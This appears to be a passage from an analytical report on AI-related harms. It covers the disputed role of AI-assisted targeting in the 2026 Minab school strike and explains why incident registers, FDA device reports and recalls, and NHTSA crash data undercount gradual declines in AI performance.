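On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, put the toll at at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and 95 wounded. Other counts differ somewhat. US forces used the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

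The US Department of Defense had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command, which ran the operation, has held it since. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold it until after the midterm elections, which have now passed. Most public information about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials.

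Their accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separated the two by 2016 at the latest. The school also had its own website. Just Security reports that a preliminary inquiry traced the error in the target record to old coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

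The military had chances to correct the error. Years before the strike, an analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note, but it was missed because military computer systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

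Accounts of AI's role conflict and have changed over time. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered a common human mistake in wartime. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said much the same. By September, news reports of the unreleased review listed reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the contributing causes, alongside old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only the AI system. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as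 reported in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Bloomberg and Palantir could both be right. If the database listed the building as part of a naval base, recommending it as a target would have been reasonable given that false record, whether the recommendation came from software or from a planner with a paper list. To call the strike a pattern-matching failure, investigators would need to show that the software had current information about the school and still classified it as military. No public report describes such evidence.

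Even so, AI may have made the error less likely to be caught. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though each target got more time than that because many teams worked at once and much of the planning must have come earlier. Still, the former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that people have very little time to review what such systems recommend. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

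Software could also have helped prevent the strike. AI does well at comparing old and new satellite images, and newer images showed the wall and a separate entrance. Semafor's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

### Different faults, different speeds

| Case | Fault | Strength of the evidence | How the harm came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based ranking | Wrong proxy | Strong: an audit compared scores with health | Unnoticed, through help that patients didn't get |
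| nH Predict | Possibly a wrong proxy | Allegations and press reports; the company denies them | Through individual denials, if the claims are true |
| Medicare pilot | None established, though the payment rule is a risky proxy | Hospital data and complaints | Delays, and reported denials of needed care |
| Omnilert | Misread cue, then a cancelled alert passed on | Good: an official timeline and an inspector general's report | Within 19 minutes |
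| Minab | Stale record; AI's role disputed | Press reports on an unpublished inquiry | In a single strike |

Only the cost-based ranking is known to have affected people over a long period without anyone noticing. There is no evidence that this failure developed gradually. The software favoured white patients for as long as it used cost as its target, repeating the same error in each year's selection. Coverage denials could do similar damage, though they are less hidden. Each patient knows about their own denial but can't tell whether it was a rare mistake or one of thousands.

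The target record at Minab was wrong for about ten years, but it caused no harm until someone used it to choose a target. Hospitals that feed a model late blood pressure readings have a related problem, though their errors are spread over many patients and appear as a trend on a chart. Anyone using a target record can check its age before acting on it, without knowing what is in the building. If CNN's sources are right, people had asked for this check.

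## What incident registers and recalls can and cannot count

Regulators and volunteers collect reports of AI failures in registers, and researchers and journalists count the entries. The counts depend on who has to report, what they have to report, and whether anybody noticed the failure and connected it to the AI. People notice a sudden failure more easily than a gradual one, so a gradual failure can do more harm and still produce fewer reports.

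### How reports reach the registers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and anyone may report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, covering devices of every kind, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

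The FDA also lists recalls, in which a company corrects a product or takes it off the market, usually voluntarily. A fault appears on this list only after someone has found it and decided it needs correcting.

NHTSA has required vehicle crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which applies to about a hundred named companies. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. With level 2 driver assistance, a crash must be reported only if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. With automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, and many that only damaged property.

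Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A company whose cars transmit this data can therefore report more crashes than a rival even if its cars are no worse. Companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project with volunteer contributors, accepts submissions from anyone, many of them news stories. Its entries were numbered up to about 1,700 by September 2026. Its *About* page credits one editor with 902 new incidents, so roughly half the collection seems to depend on what one person found and had time to process. A rise in entries may also mean only that editors are catching up on old cases. The *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page, for example, lists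 the 2022 arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant among its additions from September 2026.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 with the agency's recall records and found recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3 percent. Other studies give similar figures. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports recalls for 5.8 percent of the devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, or 4.8 percent.

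The 60 devices had 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device separately, so one underlying problem can appear several times.

Of the 182 recalls, 43.4 percent came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. But only about 3.4 percent of the AI devices had a recall in their first year, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that AI devices had a lower overall recall rate than comparable devices without AI. The high share of early recalls therefore does not mean that companies recall AI devices twice as often. The 43.4 percent also probably exaggerates how early problems tend to appear, because many AI devices were new when the study ended, and a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a late recall.

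Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an existing device and does not require a new trial on patients. Lee and colleagues checked whether the FDA's summary of each device described any clinical validation. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose summaries described none (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and the type of company. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also links missing clinical studies to a higher risk of recall. These associations don't show that testing would have prevented the recalls.

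Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch products too quickly. But large companies may also have more recalls because they employ more people to investigate complaints and sell more units, so more users can find faults. A low recall count may therefore mean that a company's products are safer or that it isn't looking for problems.

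### Reports about AI medical devices

Babic and colleagues linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. A system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app together accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these two products are worse than others, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

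Manufacturers classed 91 percent of the reports as malfunctions and two as deaths. According to the text of both death reports, the device had nothing to do with the death. In a report classed as an injury, a patient was wrongly given the all-clear after a heart scan was analyzed, but the manufacturer, HeartFlow, traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software. None of the 943 reports included where the event happened, and nearly a third had no date. Researchers could therefore hardly use them to tell whether a model was failing in one kind of setting or getting worse over time.

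*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in full by Tuoi Tre News, found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of 1,357 AI products. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The 1,401 reports were fewer than two in every 10,000 that the FDA received about all devices in that time. The small share could mean that AI devices are safe, that hospitals use relatively few of them, or that users seldom recognise a wrong output.

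Manufacturers dispute some of the reports. At least 16 alleged that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that none of the incidents harmed a patient. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, an AI program for prenatal ultrasound, mislabelled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report "does not indicate any safety issue".

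### The TruDi navigation system

The most serious allegations in the Reuters investigation concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to it in 2021. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other harmful events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured, most of them after the system showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

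Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" and that there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, which were ongoing in February 2026. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

Integra is right that a report does not prove a device caused an event. The FDA gives the same warning in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. It also advises against using the reports to compare devices or measure changes in event rates, because users under-report, reports contain errors, and nobody knows how often people use each device.

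An increase from about three reports a year to about 25 is a good reason to investigate, though surgeons may have used TruDi much more often after 2021, and publicity about AI or the lawsuits may have prompted extra reports. The AI was advertised to identify parts of a patient's anatomy and calculate a path between two points, but most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments. An error in the displayed position could come from the AI or from the older tracking system. If TruDi stored its data from these operations, investigators could rerun them with the AI functions switched off and see whether the displayed position changed.

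### Why a slow decline produces few reports

A single wrong risk score is not necessarily a malfunction, because even a well-calibrated device will give high scores to some healthy patients. Babic and colleagues point out that poor calibration appears only across many patients, so a doctor could not detect it from a single case. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find unhelpful instead of reporting it.

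Suppose two hospitals use the same software to find one type of cancer on scans, and each sees 200 patients with that cancer a month. The software normally finds 90 percent of the cancers, so it misses 20 a month at each hospital. For simplicity, assume that the radiologists miss whatever the software misses.

An update at one hospital breaks the software, which then marks nothing for a week. About 50 patients with cancer have scans that week. The software would normally have missed five of them, so the fault causes 45 extra missed diagnoses. Staff notice that the marks have disappeared, trace the affected patients and report a third of the extra misses.

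At the other hospital, the share of cancers that the software finds falls by one percentage point a month for a year. It misses two extra cancers in the first month and four in the second, rising to 24 in the twelfth. Over the year, that makes 156 extra misses, on top of the 240 cancers it would have missed anyway. Staff can't tell the extra misses from the ordinary ones, and they expect the software to miss some cancers. They report 1 percent of the 396 missed cancers.

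| | Sudden fault | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One week | One year |
| Extra missed diagnoses | 45 | 156 |
| Reports | 15 | About 4 |

Someone counting reports would think the sudden fault was nearly four times as serious as the slow decline, although the decline caused more than three times as many extra missed diagnoses. The reporting rates are invented, but the slow decline would produce fewer reports than the sudden fault unless staff reported nearly 4 percent of its misses. Its few reports would arrive about three months apart, too rarely to show a trend. The hospital with the sudden fault could also recheck one week of scans and find most of the missed cancers, while staff at the other hospital would not know they had anything to recheck.

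The registers' own rules add to this bias. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event. By default, it excludes aggregate claims that nobody can trace to identifiable events, and degraded performance without evidence of meaningful effects. A study that estimated 156 extra missed cancers without identifying a patient would probably go into the database as an "issue" rather than an incident. A manufacturer that noticed the decline and retrained its model would appear in the recall study only if it had labelled the update a recall.

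NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers only physical impacts, so it did not require Waymo to report when its cars illegally passed school buses in Austin.

### Changes to surveillance in 2025 and 2026

US agencies changed the crash-reporting order and the device database in this period, but neither change makes a gradual decline much easier to detect. In June 2025, NHTSA narrowed the order to reduce the burden on companies. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects that companies no longer have to report a level 2 crash only because the car needed towing. A fall in reports after that date may reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

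In *NHTSA's Agency Information Collection Activities (2026)*, published in May, the agency declined to make companies report near misses or total mileage. It said reporting near misses would increase the burden on companies, and it could ask for mileage during an investigation. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare technologies. But regular figures for mileage and near misses could warn of a gradual decline in safety before it caused enough crashes to prompt an investigation. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give the public another chance to argue for requiring these figures.

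The FDA announced a new system, AEMS, which was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May 2026 and publish reports in real time. Researchers would see reports sooner, but they would still miss failures that nobody reports.

The FDA has lost some of the people who could look for such a decline. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Their work had included checking whether the AI in devices performed worse over time. A spokesperson for the US health department said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting specialists.

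Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA a performance update every three months, including any known changes in who a device is used on or where. In the invented example, each update would cover about 600 patients with cancer. The software would find about 88 percent of the cancers in the first quarter and 85 percent in the second. If its true rate were 90 percent, the first result could be chance, but the second would be very unlikely. Quarterly figures could therefore expose the decline within about six months, although hospitals may not discover the missed cancers until much later.
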